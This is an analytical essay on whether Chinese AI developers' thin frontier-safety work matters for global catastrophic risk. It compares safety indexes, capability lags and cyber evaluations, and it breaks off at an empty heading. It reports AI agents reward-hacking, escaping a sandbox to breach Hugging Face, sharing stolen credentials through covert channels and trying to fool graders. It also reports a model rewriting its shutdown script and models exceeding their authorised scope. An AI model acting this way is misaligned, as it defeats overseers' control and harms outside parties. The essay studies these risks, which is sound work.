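# How much Chinese AI developers' limited frontier-safety work matters for global catastrophic risk

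## What do Chinese AI developers do about catastrophic risk, and why is its importance disputed?

Several Chinese companies build large language models (the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants) that rank not far behind the best American ones. DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, is the best known abroad. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud-computing group, makes the Qwen models. Two start-ups, Moonshot and MiniMax, make the Kimi and MiniMax models, respectively. Z.ai makes the GLM models. Developers from Tsinghua University started it as Zhipu AI, and it had taken its current English name by mid-2025, according to Lingua Sinica's *China Chatbot 26*.

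OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their best models on their own servers, while Chinese companies mostly release their models' weights, the numbers that training sets and that determine what a model produces. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall copies that others have already made. Users can reach a closed model only through the servers of its developer or a licensed host. According to ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI in 2025, Wrapped*, nearly every notable Chinese model of 2025 was open-weight; DeepSeek set the pattern, Moonshot showed with Kimi K2 in July that a start-up with less capital could follow it, and Z.ai, Alibaba and MiniMax came after. DeepSeek runs its models as an online service and also releases the weights, mostly under the permissive MIT licence, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

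Global catastrophic risk is the chance of a disaster that kills a large share of humanity or permanently damages civilisation. AI could contribute to it through misuse, such as someone using a model to help make a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure. The relevant measure is uplift, which is how much the model raises that person's chance of success compared with using only search engines, textbooks and expert acquaintances. AI could also contribute through misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. At the extreme, people could lose control of the system, meaning they could no longer reliably correct it or shut it down.

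Frontier-safety work is a developer's effort to find and reduce catastrophic risks in its most capable models. It includes dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can help with or carry out acts such as cyberattacks or weapon-making, and a frontier safety framework, which is a published set of rules for which test results trigger which precautions. Filtering offensive or politically banned content is separate work, and a company can do it thoroughly without checking whether its model could help someone culture a pathogen.

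Model-level safeguards are refusals that the developer trains into the weights. System-level safeguards are filters and monitoring that run around the model on the provider's servers. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, explains that system-level safeguards do not come with a download. Someone who downloads the weights therefore gets an unfiltered model unless they build their own filters. ChinaTechNews reported that when Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, tested a DeepSeek model, the model tried to rewrite its shutdown script at a rate of 40% without the provider's filters and 12% with them.

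Arguments about open models often rely on the concept of marginal risk, which is the risk that a release adds beyond that of the models and information already available. Its size depends heavily on the baseline. If five companies release similar models in the same season, each release has a small marginal risk because the other four are available, but the five together may have added a great deal of risk. A judgement about Chinese developers in general has to consider their releases together.

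### What the companies publish

SemiAnalysis, a Californian technology research firm, has made the broadest count of Chinese safety disclosures. It reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies, including all five named above, released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis could match a published safety result to the specific model in 31 cases (3.6%), and that only nine of those results had appeared by the model's launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure at all for 813 models.

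The 3.6% figure could be too low or too high as a measure of testing for catastrophic risk. Nine companies did not produce 857 frontier models in under six years, so the total must include many small or specialised releases whose testing hardly bears on catastrophe. But "safety result" is a wider category than dangerous-capability evaluation, so some of the 31 may have nothing to do with extreme risks. The figure for results available by launch is probably more useful, because a test published after the weights cannot inform the decision to release them.

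The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the best source for comparing Chinese companies with American ones. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gave seven outside experts evidence on nine companies, collected up to 3 June 2026. The experts graded each company in six domains. The table shows the scores for four of those domains and the overall score, on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). The index did not cover Moonshot or MiniMax.

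| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | D+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | D | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | F | D- |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | D- | F | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | D- | F | C- |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F | D- |
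| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F |

The Chinese companies did worst in the domains most relevant to catastrophic risk. All three failed risk assessment, which covers dangerous-capability evaluations and outside testing, and existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of very capable systems. On current harms, where standard safety benchmarks count heavily, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud scored higher than Meta and xAI. Their ordinary product safety therefore looks comparable to that of some American rivals, but they lag on extreme risks.

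None of the three had published a safety framework, and the reviewers attributed the companies' ratings largely to Chinese regulation rather than to the companies' own initiative. They praised Z.ai for being more open than its Chinese peers and having some means of responding to incidents, and Alibaba Cloud for disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendencies towards misalignment. But they described leaving the long-term question of controlling highly advanced systems entirely to government guidance as "complete passivity".

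These grades reflect what companies disclose. The Future of Life Institute concedes that public evidence makes it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice, and neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba Cloud answered its questionnaire, though Z.ai did. Safety work is also weak at some companies outside China. xAI, which is American, and Mistral, which is French, both failed overall. No company scored above C+, and none had run human uplift trials on the flagship model under review. These trials are controlled experiments that measure how much a model helps people do harm.

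DeepSeek has the lowest score of the three Chinese developers, and its late-2025 release of V3.2 became a standard example of poor safety practice. DeepSeek described the model as only slightly behind the top American ones, but, as Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* pointed out, the company did not appear to have tested its safety before putting the weights online. On 3 December 2026, six months after the index's evidence cutoff, DeepSeek published its first risk-management policy, which covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

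### The companies' defence

In The Star's *Chinese AI firms defend safety practices, push back on Western criticism*, Chinese industry insiders say that Chinese companies are mitigating AI risks in their own way and that outsiders should not judge them through a Western lens. A related argument is that Chinese companies answer to the state, while American ones largely write their own safety rules. Carr (2026), in *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI*, argues that China has an extensive system of rules, assessments, filings, technical standards and official oversight, which Western accounts tend to leave out. Some testing also happens outside the companies. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, invited developers to register their models for safety evaluations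 in June and July 2026, with certificates and public results to follow.

This reply is partly right. The companies may well run tests they never publish, and the SemiAnalysis count cannot rule that out. A developer that must satisfy a regulator has less reason to publish long documents than one that must satisfy journalists and investors.

The complaint that the index views Chinese developers through a Western lens is weaker than it sounds. The Future of Life Institute briefed its reviewers on Chinese law in each domain to put the evidence in context, and one of the seven, Yi Zeng, is a professor at Renmin University in Beijing. Private testing also does less good when a model's weights are public. A company with a closed model can respond to a worrying result by tightening its own filters, but once the weights are public, people unknown to the developer run the model, and they cannot guard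 against a weakness nobody has told them about. Chinese law imposes strict duties on content and registration, but a developer could meet them without anyone having checked whether its model helps with weapons.

### Two views of what follows

People can agree on these facts and still disagree about how much they matter. On one view, catastrophic risk depends mainly on whoever builds the most capable systems, because new dangers appear there first. Recent events support this view. Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities, in virtually every major operating system and browser. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute described Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies they scored highest, as "racing towards recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that builds better AI, at the risk of an irreversible loss of control. If catastrophe comes from a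 system more capable than any that exists today, a company some months behind will face the danger only after the leader has, and by then its precautions may make little difference.

The other view is that a leading developer's caution protects the world only until someone else releases a model with the same abilities. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* argues that the wide adoption of Chinese open-weight models may affect AI safety, governance and competition around the world. Test results from Anthropic's security researchers, quoted by the software developer Willison (2026), also support this view. On 100 tasks from an internal test of attacks on compiled programs, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 took full control of a program in 4% of trials and Claude Mythos Preview in 6%, while the earlier GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. These success rates are low and cover only one kind of task, but they put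 a Chinese model close to an ability that had led Anthropic to restrict its own model.

Some of the disagreement comes from people discussing different risks. In the American debate of mid-2026, the China technology specialist Samm Sacks argued that safety depends on "who owns and operates" the server a model runs on (Semafor, *Chinese open-weight models reignite AI safety debate*). This is a good answer to the fear that user data will flow to China, since a company can run the model on its own machines. But running the model on one's own machines also lets an attacker escape the provider's filters, which makes misuse easier. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) proposes mandatory safety testing for every model, regardless of the developer's nationality.

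### What it means for safety practice to "matter"

The two camps also tend to measure different quantities. One asks how dangerous Chinese models are and the other how much Chinese safety practice could alter the danger. The second quantity is the useful one for deciding what to do, and it is a difference:

importance = (risk of global catastrophe under present practice) − (risk under better practice)

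Better practice here means roughly what the most careful companies do or could credibly do: testing for dangerous capabilities before release, publishing the results, setting thresholds in advance, and delaying or withholding the release of a model's weights if it crosses them. The comparison between current and better practice holds fixed whatever Chinese practice does not influence. It includes reactions to the change, so if greater care in China made American companies more careful, the resulting reduction in risk would count.

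Even when a danger is large, better practice may reduce it only slightly. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose Chinese open models together add 10 chances in 10,000 of a catastrophe over some period. If better practice meant firmer refusals, and capable attackers could strip those out within days, the added risk might fall only to 9 in 10,000. The importance of better practice, measured by that reduction, would be 1 in 10,000. If better practice meant withholding the most dangerous weights, the added risk might fall to 2 in 10,000, a reduction of 8. That reduction would be smaller if another developer, Chinese or not, soon released an equivalent model.

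Another limit is that even the best-rated companies scored poorly. Anthropic and OpenAI earned the highest mark for existential safety, a D+, and the same reviewers called the methods they use "entirely inadequate". A Chinese company that copied those methods perfectly might therefore reduce the risk from misalignment only modestly.

### Four routes to global risk

The size of that difference depends on how a Chinese developer's practices could affect the rest of the world. The most direct route is misuse of the weights. Someone could download a capable model, remove its refusals and use it to plan an attack without the developer or any government knowing. How much danger this adds depends on uplift and marginal risk. Better practices can reduce that danger only before release, through what the developer trains into the model or a decision not to publish it.

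Agents, which are models with tools and permission to act over many steps without approval of each one, can also cause harm with no malicious person involved. Companies in many countries build agents on Chinese weights, and a flaw in the weights is present in every product built on them. When a Chinese safety group tested DeepSeek's latest model on long tasks, it found better controls than in the company's previous models. But the model could still switch off a program meant to stop it, exploit gaps in the monitoring and follow instructions to deceive, as AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reported. The developer shares the work of preventing such harm with whoever deploys the agent, who can limit its permissions and monitor what it does.

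A third possibility is that a Chinese system becomes the most capable in the world. In June 2026 Z.ai's co-founder Jie Tang told Elon Musk that China would have a model on a par with Mythos before the end of the year, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. Anthropic had already built Mythos, so matching it would fall some way short of taking the lead. But if a Chinese company did take the lead, the two views would agree, because anyone who thinks the leader sets the risk would have to treat that company's safety practice as the most important in the world. The weights of such a system might never be public. Chinese regulators were considering limits on overseas access to the country's most advanced models, according to a Reuters report that ChinaTalk cites.

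The last way Chinese developers' safety work could affect catastrophic risk is by changing how careful their rivals are with their own models. A developer that expects a competitor to release first has an incentive to shorten or weaken its safety work (race pressure). The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous thresholds, and that some cited what competitors might do. Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of a pause, on condition that companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time on terms that each can verify. American companies also race one another, and would do so even if DeepSeek did not exist, so safer practice in China could relieve the pressure only to the extent that Chinese competitors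 cause it.

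## Does whoever leads in capability set most of the risk?

The case for answering yes rests on four premises:

1. Dangerous new abilities appear first in the systems of the most capable developer.
2. That developer runs those systems internally before releasing them, often with fewer safeguards than its customers' versions have.
3. The first system that can automate AI research, or that people cannot correct or shut down, may settle the outcome for everyone.
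4. Followers take over the leader's safety fixes along with its methods.

If all four are true, a company some months behind adds little to total risk, because the leader has already either found a remedy for each danger or failed to. Safety work then does the most good at the leading company. The argument also holds if two or three companies trade the lead.

### Where new abilities appear

Some of the best evidence on this comes from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests models before and after release. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, it reported that the most capable models on its cyber tests had consistently been closed, and that open models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. Gains at the frontier can also be large. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular describes tests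 it ran with OpenAI. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges built on real systems, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

On 1 December 2026 the institute published a result that shows how quickly frontier AI is advancing. It tested three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute built the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier simulations, Zero Energy had no weak route left by the designers for models to find, so a model had to discover its own way in. The table combines the success rates with the median times and costs given by Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

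| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its simulations before. No model had completed an attack on the institute's small, weakly defended network until April, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so.

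Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The network had automated defences but no security team responding to alarms, so the test could not show whether a model would escape detection. A configuration error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute intended. They had no login details, but they began roughly where an attacker with an existing foothold would. The network was also smaller than most corporate ones, so it had fewer ways in but less to navigate.

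The setup error weakens any claim that these models can break into a well-defended company from outside. It matters less for comparing models, because GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every attempt on the same network. The institute has not yet run other companies' models on Zero Energy, so the result shows how fast OpenAI's models improved but not how far ahead of other companies' models they are.

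A ranking of tested models also omits any model outsiders haven't seen. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, thinks it "quite possible" that China privately has very strong models, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. Pukar Hamal, who runs SecurityPal AI, replied that China lacks the advanced chips and data to compete at the frontier. Hamal's point makes a large hidden lead unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one in a single field such as hacking.

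What a model can do also depends on the software around it, which gives it tools and divides up its work. The security firm Aisle claimed in June that its system already outperformed Mythos on several tasks. If so, someone with a less capable model and better software can sometimes reach a dangerous ability first. The premise therefore usually holds, but it has been measured best for cyberattacks and is less certain in other areas.

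### What leaders' systems do before release

Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI systems, argued in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that AI companies will first use their most advanced systems internally. OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra fits that account. While the model was still unreleased, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability in its safety framework. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal.

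The intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, shows what can go wrong at this stage. According to OpenAI's technical report, it arose from internal tests in July 2026. OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, which tests whether models can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. The agents ran in a sandbox meant to be cut off from the internet, and OpenAI had disabled some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Most of the damage came from a research model that few OpenAI staff used and that the company never intended to release, while agents running GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

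On 8 and 9 July the agents reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a server that supplied them with software packages. They inferred that Hugging Face might host answers to their test tasks, and broke in by combining user credentials they found exposed in a public dataset with flaws in Hugging Face's systems. They ran code on 41 of the machines that process its datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours they went from controlling one worker process to having administrator access across several clusters of machines. Agents in separate test runs shared stolen credentials and techniques that worked by leaving messages in the names of Artifactory's folders.

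OpenAI attributes the behaviour to reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score in a way its trainers did not intend. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Earlier training had encouraged reward hacking. In one case, an agent that had to recreate a software library broke into the place that held the original, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI's later review found that such cheating became more common as training went on.

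Staff had several chances to intervene. One OpenAI team noticed the agents' messages and some forbidden internet access around late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. On 5 July responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory. They shut down the compromised server and blocked the flaws they knew of. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents began to find another way out the next day.

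Hugging Face detected the break-in and published a notice on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July, a day after a separate alarm about activity inside its systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents involved in that activity had gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure. By 25 July OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model.

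The incident strongly supports the premise about internal use, because customers had no access to the model that did most of the harm. A company that publishes a careful release policy can still have its worst accident before the policy applies. However, OpenAI chose to run this kind of test without safeguards. It later repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software from its customers' version, and found that the agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold.

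### More danger, or more disclosure?

OpenAI was not alone. Over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security evaluations, according to Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. Three of those four companies have the highest scores in the Future of Life Institute's index. No Chinese developer has a comparable public record, which someone could take as proof that the danger lies with the leaders. But the public record depends on more than how often things go wrong:

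disclosed incidents = incidents that happen × share that someone detects × share of those that become public

Suppose two hypothetical companies each have 20 incidents in a year. One detects 50% of them and publishes 80% of those it detects, so the public learns of eight. The other detects 10% and publishes 10% of those, so the public most likely learns of none.

OpenAI's account suggests that the detection term varies a great deal. After the incident, OpenAI reviewed the recorded reasoning and outputs of millions of past runs and found that agents had occasionally improvised channels to one another during training. A developer that keeps fewer such records, or has nobody assigned to read them, would miss the same behaviour. Chinese models are capable of similar behaviour. In Concordia AI's tests, DeepSeek's model tried to rewrite its shutdown script.

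Attacks on outsiders are harder to hide, because the victim may notice. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement when OpenAI came forward five days later. Hugging Face's own investigation had turned up OpenAI's server name, so the source might have become known even if OpenAI had not come forward. If Chinese developers' agents had caused several break-ins on that scale, foreign victims would probably have found some of them. Under-reporting can therefore explain a gap in small and internal incidents much better than a gap in large external ones.

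Capability explains part of the severity. The July agents found previously unknown flaws and chained them together, which a weaker model could not have done. But comparing the two models involved suggests that training matters too. The research model was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be unusually persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Any developer that rewards persistence and sets impossible tasks could produce the same tendency. In most of the summer's cases, the models got in by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials, which does not require a frontier model.

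The best-resourced safety programmes in the industry have not prevented serious misbehaviour, so a Chinese company that matched them would still have accidents. The lack of similar reports from China is weak evidence that such misbehaviour is not happening there. OpenAI's later models may be an improvement. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra stays within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that it still exceeded that scope in outside tests.

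### Could the first system settle the outcome?

The idea that the first system of a certain kind matters more than all later ones is much older than language models. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that the first "ultraintelligent machine" would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and so would set off rapid improvement.

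In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that whether one project could get far enough ahead to dominate the world depends on how quickly a system goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Two independent projects are unlikely to be making that transition at the same time if it takes days or weeks, but several could be if it takes years.

The answer depends on how long the climb takes compared with the leader's head start. If the leader were six months ahead and the climb took six weeks, the leader would finish before the follower began. If the climb took three years, the follower would begin with five-sixths of the leader's climb remaining, and the follower's safety practices would matter for most of the period. These calculations assume a fixed head start, but the lead would grow if the leader's AI sped up its research and disappear if someone stole its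 model.

Nobody has yet observed such a climb to the end, so this premise rests more on argument than on observation. The July incident bears on only a small part of it. The agents escaped their sandbox, and OpenAI took about ten days to notice, but it could shut them down once it understood what was happening. OpenAI found that models had sometimes tried to tamper with their outputs and message logs to fool the automated graders, but none of the attempts it observed to alter the record of their actions changed the logs that graders and monitors see. It found little sign that the models had tried to deceive human reviewers. People kept control in that case, though they were slow to notice the problem and the models were trying to pass a test, not to avoid correction.

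The argument depends mostly on the premise that AI capabilities will climb quickly. Someone who thinks this likely can accept every fact about Chinese safety practice and still regard it as secondary, because the outcome would depend on one company's model over a few weeks. But if they expect a slow climb, they have to care about every developer that will reach the same abilities.

### Followers can take the methods without the fixes

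A leader's methods spread. OpenAI expects attackers to copy and refine groups of cooperating agents like those in the July incident, and to use them deliberately. Safety fixes spread less evenly, and the response to the incident shows why.

Some fixes require no effort from followers. OpenAI reported the flaws in Artifactory to its maker, JFrog, and helped check the patches, so every company that installs the update is better protected, whichever model attacks it. Published research also helps, because a Chinese developer can read OpenAI's report for free and learn to remove impossible tasks from its tests.

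Most of the other fixes cost money or slow work down. For example, OpenAI is isolating its research systems behind several independent layers of security and monitoring its models' reasoning during training. A follower has to choose to pay for such measures, and it can score well on public benchmarks without them. Staff who have never seen their own agents break out may also doubt that the measures are worth the expense.

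The hundredfold reduction on ExploitGym came from instructions and software around the model, which are not included with downloaded weights. The fourth premise can therefore hold for closed services if the follower is willing, but it fails for open-weight models where the leader relied most on system-level safeguards. A follower can develop a model with a dangerous ability months after the leader has learned to contain that ability, and still release the model without the containment.

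### When the follower adds more risk than the leader

The argument also leaves out harms that need only a fixed level of ability. A model that can help with an attack can still do so after better models appear. For these harms, the important date is when people who would misuse the ability can get it, which may be months after the leader's model reached it. The National Cyber Security Centre has seen a rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, with cheap open models among the tools used, even though the attackers exploit only familiar weaknesses (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, 2026).

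A supporter of the argument can fairly reply that without the leader's advance, the follower would take longer to reach the same capability, and the world would have more time to prepare. But the institute describes the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare, which is valuable only if the follower's release eventually brings the danger. If the follower released its model later, or never, the risk would be lower even if the leader changed nothing.

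Access can differ enough that a careful leader adds less misuse risk than a careless follower with a weaker model. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of test requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer model complied about a fifth as often, even though it was far more capable. OpenAI also restricts accounts it considers risky and vets users who want a more permissive version.

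Those protections still fail sometimes. If attempts were independent, Astra's 8.5% failure rate would give someone about a 59% chance of getting through at least once in ten tries. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI can ban an account that keeps trying, but nobody can ban the owner of a downloaded copy. In its tests of DeepSeek V4-Pro, the AI Security Institute got past the model's occasional refusals by asking a few more times.

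Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues in Hall's *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* that once capable models are freely available, restricting American developers is unlikely to keep comparable abilities from malicious people. Restrictions can also hinder defenders. Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to investigate the July break-in because the commercial American models it tried first refused to analyse some of the malicious code.

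Stoica's argument is stronger for abilities that open models already have than for those they lack, where a leader's restrictions still delay access.

### Which catastrophes the argument covers

The argument that the capability leader sets most of the risk is strongest for loss of control of a system more capable than any that exists today. Such a system would probably appear first at a leading developer and run there before the public knew of it, with some safeguards off. If it could improve itself quickly, events inside that company might determine the outcome before a follower's choices could matter. On present evidence, this is most likely to happen at an American company, so better safety work in China would reduce this risk only a little.

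The argument that the leader sets most of the risk is weaker if the leader reaches dangerous capabilities safely. A follower would then approach the same capabilities, and it could lose control of its own system unless it had adopted the leader's precautions or the leader had used its advantage to protect everyone else.

The leading developers determine most of the risk from new kinds of cyberattack on well-defended infrastructure, but only while no open model can carry out these attacks. During that time, most of the danger comes from the leaders' own accidents and from customers who get past their safeguards. Once an open model can carry out the same attacks, the danger also depends on what its developer chose to release and how well defenders prepared in the meantime.

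The argument that the capability leader sets most of the risk applies least well to catastrophes that a malicious group could cause once it had a certain level of help, such as an engineered pandemic if a model supplied the missing expertise. It also leaves out accidents among large numbers of ordinary AI agents, which can happen without frontier capabilities. In both cases, a developer months behind the frontier can add a great deal of risk by making sufficiently capable models available to many more people.

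## How far behind are Chinese models, and what would follow if one took the lead?

Estimates of how far Chinese models trailed American ones in 2026 range from about three to eight months. Much of the variation comes from the choice of tests.

### From test scores to months

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, borrows its method from exam design. It treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions, then fits one number for each model's ability and one for each task's difficulty. The chance that a model solves a task depends only on the difference between the two. On CAISI's scale, a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task:

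ratio of odds = 10^(difference in points ÷ 400)

CAISI (2026) scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1260. On this scale, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by ten. Opus 4.6's lead of almost exactly 200 points over the DeepSeek model therefore multiplies the odds by about 3.2, and GPT-5.5's lead of 460 points multiplies them by about 14. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves 20% of the time, which means odds of 0.25, Opus 4.6 would have odds of about 0.79, or a 44% chance, and GPT-5.5 would have a 78% chance.

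On an easy task, the same 200 points raise a model's chance of success only slightly, for example from 95% to 98%. Tests that most models pass therefore make trailing models look closer to the leaders than they are. On three mathematics benchmarks, DeepSeek's model scored 96% or 97% and GPT-5.5 scored between 96% and 100%. On PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another programming language, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

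One way to measure a model's lag is to count the time between the first closed model reaching a given score and the follower's release with the same score. Using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found a lag of 3.4 months for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which tied with GPT-5.4 at 51 points. The best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, had 60. Z.ai might need much longer than 3.4 months to reach that score, especially if the leaders had just made an unusually large jump.

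### The estimates

CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones. The AI Security Institute (AISI) and the research group Epoch AI compare open-weight models with closed ones, which is nearly the same comparison because the strongest open models are Chinese. The table uses two CAISI evaluations, the second of which is *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), and two from AISI, the later of which is *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The Epoch AI figure comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. "Single skills" are short tasks such as analysing a compiled program, and "simulated networks" are tests in which a model must carry an attack through many steps.

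| Tester | Chinese model | Tests | Closed model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | Five domains | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Overall | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 4 months |
| AI Security Institute | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Single cyber skills | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
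| AI Security Institute | GLM-5.2 | Single cyber skills | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AI Security Institute | GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Cyber index | – | 6–7 months |
| AISI | Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | Three new simulated networks | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | About 4 months |

Epoch AI found that the best open models had trailed in general ability by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap was 8 points on its index, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

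CAISI and AISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July. ExploitBench, one of their two main tests, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. According to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The most capable models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

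The second test, The Last Ones, simulates a company network with about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the 32-step attack on it. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, while the two most reliable American models finished it in six and seven. If Kimi K3's true success rate were one in ten, ten independent attempts would have about a 65% chance of producing at least one success. But the simulated network had no active defenders, and on a real network the failed attempts could alert them.

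GLM-5.3 followed in August. In Z.ai's own tests, reported by the journalists Baptista and Chen, it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, against 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. CyberGym tests whether a model can find and confirm security flaws. GLM-5.3 was far behind at turning flaws into working attacks, scoring 54.4% on ExploitBench against 78.0%. In a separate six-hour test, it completed 130 attack-development tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247.

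### Has the lag in cyber disappeared?

In a joint report, the House Committee on Homeland Security and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party made the boldest claim about GLM-5.3. They cited an American developer's finding that the model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, and concluded that Americans can no longer assume a safe six-month lead in areas such as cybersecurity.

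Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3, like Anthropic's Mythos Preview, is strong at building exploits from start to finish without human help. The two models took full control of programs at similar rates in Anthropic's tests, which fits that description. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in emphasizing the danger of its rival's model, but CAISI also judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open model yet.

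Even so, Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so matching that model still meant a four-month lag. The comparison supports the committees' point that six months overestimates the lag for this skill, but it doesn't show that Chinese developers had caught up with the frontier. By August, Anthropic had Mythos 5, which was much better than GLM-5.3 at building exploits, even in Z.ai's own results.

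### Why the estimates differ

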